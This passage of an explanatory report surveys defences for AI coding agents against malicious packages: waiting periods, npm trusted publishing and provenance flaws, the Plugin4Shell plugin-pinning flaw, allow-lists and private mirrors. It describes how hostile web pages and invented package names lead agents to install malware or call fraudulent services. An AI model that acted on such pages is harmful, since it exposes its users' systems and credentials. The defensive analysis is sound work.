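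### How long to wait for a new release

A waiting period makes the package manager ignore any release younger than a set number of days, in the hope that somebody else finds any malware first. The right length depends on how quickly people discover malicious releases, which varies enormously across known cases.

The malicious litellm versions were downloaded more than 119,000 times in under three hours, according to the incident report that Bagmar and Saraf cite. Users who waited a day before installing new releases would have avoided them.

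The MALFEX campaign is at the other extreme. Attackers had published eight malicious npm packages since August 2023, which had reached 40,000 downloads by October 2026 (Arghire, *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads*, 2026). Waiting a few days before installing a package does little if nobody reports it for months. Some of the eight still had no published advisory by then (eSecurity Planet, *Malicious npm Packages Hit 40,000 Downloads as Advisory Gaps Persist*, 2026), so a database lookup would have missed them.

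Two cases are too few to establish a typical detection time, but the difference between them makes sense because many people use litellm and would notice if it behaved oddly, while few look closely at an obscure package. Waiting periods therefore probably work best against hijacked popular packages and worst against new packages that attackers create for agents to find.

If everybody waited to install new versions, fewer people would notice malware in them, but some detection doesn't depend on users. GitHub, which owns npm, scans new npm package versions for malware, and more than 30,000 packages go onto the registry each day. npm also offers staged publishing, in which a new version waits for a maintainer's approval. Since September 2026, maintainers can approve a staged version only after the malware scan has finished, according to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for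 npm* (2026).

A waiting period needs to cover dependencies as well as the packages the agent names. The PromptMink attackers, for example, could add a new malicious package as a dependency of an old bait package. A package manager that checked only the bait's age would have installed the new package immediately.

The main drawback of a waiting period is that it delays security fixes along with everything else. A company therefore needs a way to make exceptions for urgent updates. If the agent can grant exceptions itself, it might grant one to a malicious release that a web page describes as an urgent fix.

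### How signed provenance works

A provenance attestation is a signed record of the source code and build process that produced a package. On npm, most projects get one through trusted publishing, which became generally available in July 2025. Previously, a project that published automatically had to store a long-lived, password-like token, and anyone who stole it could publish under the project's name.

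Trusted publishing replaces that token with an exchange between npm and the service that builds the package. Zorz (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*, describes how this works with GitHub. With the signing service Sigstore included, a release goes through these steps:

1. The maintainer tells npm which GitHub repository may publish the package, and which workflow file in it. A workflow file lists the steps that GitHub runs to build and release the software.
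2. When the workflow runs, GitHub gives it a signed token that identifies the repository and the workflow.
3. npm compares the token with the maintainer's settings. If they match, npm issues a publishing credential that expires within minutes.
4. The workflow also uses its GitHub identity to get a short-lived certificate from Sigstore. It signs a record that contains the package's hash, the repository and the workflow, and Sigstore adds an entry to a public log.
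5. Anyone who downloads the package can check the signature and compare the hash in the record with the hash of the file.

If the signature is valid and the hash matches, the user knows that the file came from the stated workflow. This check can expose a package falsely presented as coming from a well-known project.

A provenance attestation doesn't show that a package's code is safe or that the package is the one the user needs. An attacker can register a package name that models tend to invent, build the malware in their own public repository, and receive a valid attestation. A useful check would compare the repository in the attestation with the one the user expects, but an agent that has just learned of the package may know the expected repository only from the page that recommended the package.

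A missing attestation doesn't reveal much either. npm generates one automatically only when a project publishes a public package from a public repository through trusted publishing, which was still optional and unevenly adopted as of August 2026, according to InfoQ (2026). Some careful maintainers also avoid automated publishing. The OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects, ranks publishing from a maintainer's own computer with strong two-factor login as the most secure method, and recommends it especially for security-critical libraries with a few trusted maintainers. A company that required an npm attestation for every package would probably reject some of those libraries.

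A sudden change is more informative. GitHub says that when a package stops using trusted publishing, the open-source community investigates whether an attacker has published a version with stolen credentials.

Many developers want authors to sign packages themselves, which would link a release to a person instead of a build. InfoQ reports that npm has declined to adopt this for a decade because it might deter contributors.

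### Genuine attestations on malicious packages

When npm introduced trusted publishing, GitHub (2025) said npm would accept releases only from the workflow a maintainer had authorised. Attackers have since found ways to publish malware through that workflow or one that npm can't distinguish from it.

On 1 June 2026, more than 30 packages containing a worm that steals credentials appeared under one of Red Hat's npm prefixes. *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (Proulx, 2026) explains that the attackers had taken over a maintainer's account and added a fake release workflow to temporary branches, which are side copies of a project's code. npm accepted the releases because it checked the workflow's filename but not its branch. Red Hat's protection for its main branch did not stop them because the attackers never touched that branch.

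The malicious packages carried valid attestations that correctly recorded the temporary branches, but nobody checked them. A tool that compared the branch with the one used for earlier releases could have flagged the change. Provenance is therefore more useful when compared across releases than when checked only for its presence.

Maintainers can also prevent some attacks of this kind. Arrange Act Assert's *The trusted publishing setting that would have blocked the npm snapshot-branch attacks* explains that many projects leave one optional field in their trusted publishing settings blank, and that filling it in takes about five minutes per package. An agent's user can't change this setting for someone else's package.

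The GHAPPIER campaign is another case like Red Hat's. In September 2026, the security company CloudSEK linked it to a compromised npm package with valid provenance, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign*.

### A repository name that changed hands

Bloom Security found a flaw in npm's trusted publishing. GitHub gives every repository a number that stays the same even if the owner renames or transfers the repository, and it includes this number in its tokens. But npm identified the repository by name until the project had published its first release through trusted publishing.

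If a maintainer had set up trusted publishing, never used it, and then renamed or deleted the repository, the old name could become available. A stranger who claimed it could publish new versions of the maintainer's package. Bloom researcher Golan Myers compares this to "a lock that checks the address on the door" (quoted in The Hacker News, *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking*, 2026).

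Bloom counted more than 1,500 exposed packages, which together had over a million downloads a month. The average package had several hundred, so most were minor. GitHub blocks the reuse of some popular repository names, and Myers told Zorz that the count already excludes names that nobody could claim. Bloom demonstrated the whole attack on its own package and repositories. Myers said it is unknown whether anyone has used it against a real project.

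A release published this way would also have a valid attestation naming the attacker's repository. That repository has the same name that the maintainer gave npm, so a user who compared only the names would see a match, even though the repository's permanent number would differ.

Bloom reported the flaw on 6 June 2026, and GitHub confirmed it three days later. Bloom says that GitHub last replied on 8 July and didn't answer six later messages. On 2 October GitHub announced that a trusted publishing setup now expires after 48 hours unless the project uses it to publish, and that the first successful release ties the setup to the repository's permanent identity. A GitHub spokesperson told Zorz that this limits the risk of trusting a name that changes owners. The spokesperson didn't say whether projects that had published before the change are also tied to a permanent identity.

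Bloom argues that agents make such flaws more dangerous because they install so many packages. Based on monitoring in dozens of organisations, it estimates that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical computer and close to 350 on a developer's, not counting dependencies. Many of these packages were probably already used by the project, since agents seldom add new dependencies to finished code.

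Bloom also says it stopped a customer's agent from installing one of the exposed packages (Adebayo, 2026, *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*). This shows that agents do encounter such packages, but an exposed package isn't necessarily malicious. Bloom also has a commercial interest in people taking the danger seriously. A person who installed a hijacked package would have been just as vulnerable as an agent.

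### Plugin4Shell

Attestations and hashes protect a user only if a program compares them with the downloaded files. In September 2026, the security company AIR Security reported in *Plugin4Shell* that the coding agents Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI had skipped this comparison for plugins, the add-ons that give an agent new tools or instructions.

Users install plugins from marketplaces. A careful marketplace reviews a plugin's code and then pins it by recording the identifier of the exact version it reviewed. Git, which stores the code's history, calculates this identifier from the contents, so different code has a different identifier. When the agent later requests the pinned version, it should receive the code that the reviewers saw.

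The four agents requested the right identifier but didn't verify that they received the matching version. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could make the request return other code while the pin still appeared to work. With automatic updates on, the malicious code could reach a user who hadn't clicked anything, and it ran with that user's permissions.

The attacker needs control of the repository, which is harder to get than a web page, but repositories sometimes change hands. In earlier research, AIR Security took over the repositories behind 925 agent skills already in use, affecting 134,000 agents by its own count. The company sells a plugin marketplace and a filter, and reports that customers who used them were not affected by Plugin4Shell.

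*Plugin4Shell* (Sakis, 2026) reports that Anthropic fixed the flaw in Claude Code 2.1.179 and OpenAI fixed it in Codex 0.146.0. As of 21 September, GitHub had not released a fix for Copilot, and Gemini CLI would not get one because Google had discontinued it. AIR Security argues that a marketplace can't fully solve the problem because the agent itself fetches the code. A marketplace that accepted only plugins hosted on GitHub would block one form of the attack but not the form that affects Gemini CLI.

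Some plugins have no pin for an attacker to bypass. Red Hat (2026) describes Claude Code plugin updates that use neither a fixed version nor a hash. A user who reinstalls such a plugin gets whatever code is in the repository at that moment.

Plugin4Shell is less relevant to web search than the attacks on packages, because people usually choose plugins in advance. It matters here because a company using a reviewed plugin pinned to a fixed version was still vulnerable. A company that relies on pins can test them by offering the agent harmless code that doesn't match the pin and confirming that the agent refuses it.

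### Approved packages and private mirrors

A company can keep an allow-list of approved packages and refuse everything else, whereas the other checks look for signs that a package is bad. Companies often enforce the list with a private mirror, a registry of their own that holds copies of the approved packages. If an agent requests a package that it found on a hostile page, the installation fails because the mirror doesn't have it, even if the page is convincing and the package is months old.

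The mirror has to replace the public registry, because a package manager that checks both is vulnerable to dependency confusion. The sandbox also has to block direct connections to PyPI and npm, or an agent can bypass the mirror by naming the public registry in its command.

Bagmar and Saraf propose a less strict policy based on the source:

| Source | Proposed response |
|---|---|
| PyPI | Install, and warn about known vulnerabilities |
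| PyPI's registry for test uploads | Warn |
| A private registry that the user has configured | Install without a warning |
| Any other registry | Block until a person confirms |
| Any registry without an encrypted connection | Block |

They found that no agent or package manager had this policy built in as of July 2026. Their prototype is slightly more lenient because it accepts the test registry without a warning. The policy would block the untrusted registries in their experiments but would do little against a malicious package on PyPI, where anyone can publish. The third row is safe only if the company controls the configuration, because a project's files can also change the installer's settings.

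An allow-list is stronger but takes more work, because somebody has to examine each package and everything it depends on. Developers who need a new package have to wait, which gives them a reason to bypass the list.

An allow-list of package names doesn't protect against a malicious release of a legitimate package. Companies that used Red Hat's packages had probably approved them, and the malicious versions had the same names. Companies therefore need to approve specific versions, record their hashes and allow new versions only after a waiting period.

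Human approval works better as a review of each addition to the company's allow-list than as one of many prompts during a coding session. The reviewer can check a package's age, repository, attestation and dependencies before approving it, and the agent can then install it without asking again.

### Three cases

The checks protect against different mistakes, which is easiest to see by applying them all to the same examples.

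In the first column below, an attacker has recently registered a name on PyPI that models tend to invent. The name doesn't resemble a popular package, and the attacker has built the package in a public repository. In the middle column, a web page directs the agent to the attacker's registry, which offers a malicious copy of a well-known package under the same name. In the last column, the agent writes a program that calls a fraudulent service, as in the Solana theft. The program uses a genuine package to send the requests.

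| Check | Newly registered invented name | Untrusted registry | Fraudulent remote service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Passes, because the name now exists | Passes, because the real package exists on PyPI | Sees only the genuine package |
| Age | Warns for the first 30 days | Passes if it uses PyPI's dates | Sees only the genuine package |
| Similarity | Passes | Passes, because the name is correct | Sees only the genuine package |
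| Registry | Passes, because the package is on PyPI | Blocks | Sees only the genuine package |
| Known vulnerabilities | Passes until somebody reports the package | Usually passes, because the reports concern the real package | Sees only the genuine package |
| Fixed version and hash | No earlier hash to compare | Blocks if the project has the real file's hash | Sees only the genuine package |
| Waiting period | Helps if somebody finds the malware in time | Unreliable, because the attacker's registry supplies the dates | Sees only the genuine package |
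| Signed provenance | Can pass, with the attacker's repository named | Blocks if the check requires the real project's repository | Sees only the genuine package |
| Approved list with a private mirror | Blocks | Blocks if the agent can reach only the mirror | Sees only the genuine package |

The invented-name attack is the harder of the two package attacks to catch automatically. Most checks pass because the package exists, comes from the usual registry and may have a valid signature. Age and waiting checks only delay installation, so the approved list is the only check in the table that blocks the package until someone has reviewed it.

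An untrusted registry is easier to check for, because the check needs only the registry's address, and it covers one of the agents' largest weaknesses. But the agent could still reach the same registry through an installation command that the check can't parse, so network limits are also needed.

None of these checks protects against a fraudulent service. A company would need a separate list of approved services, and someone would have to confirm who runs each new address before the finished program may connect to it.
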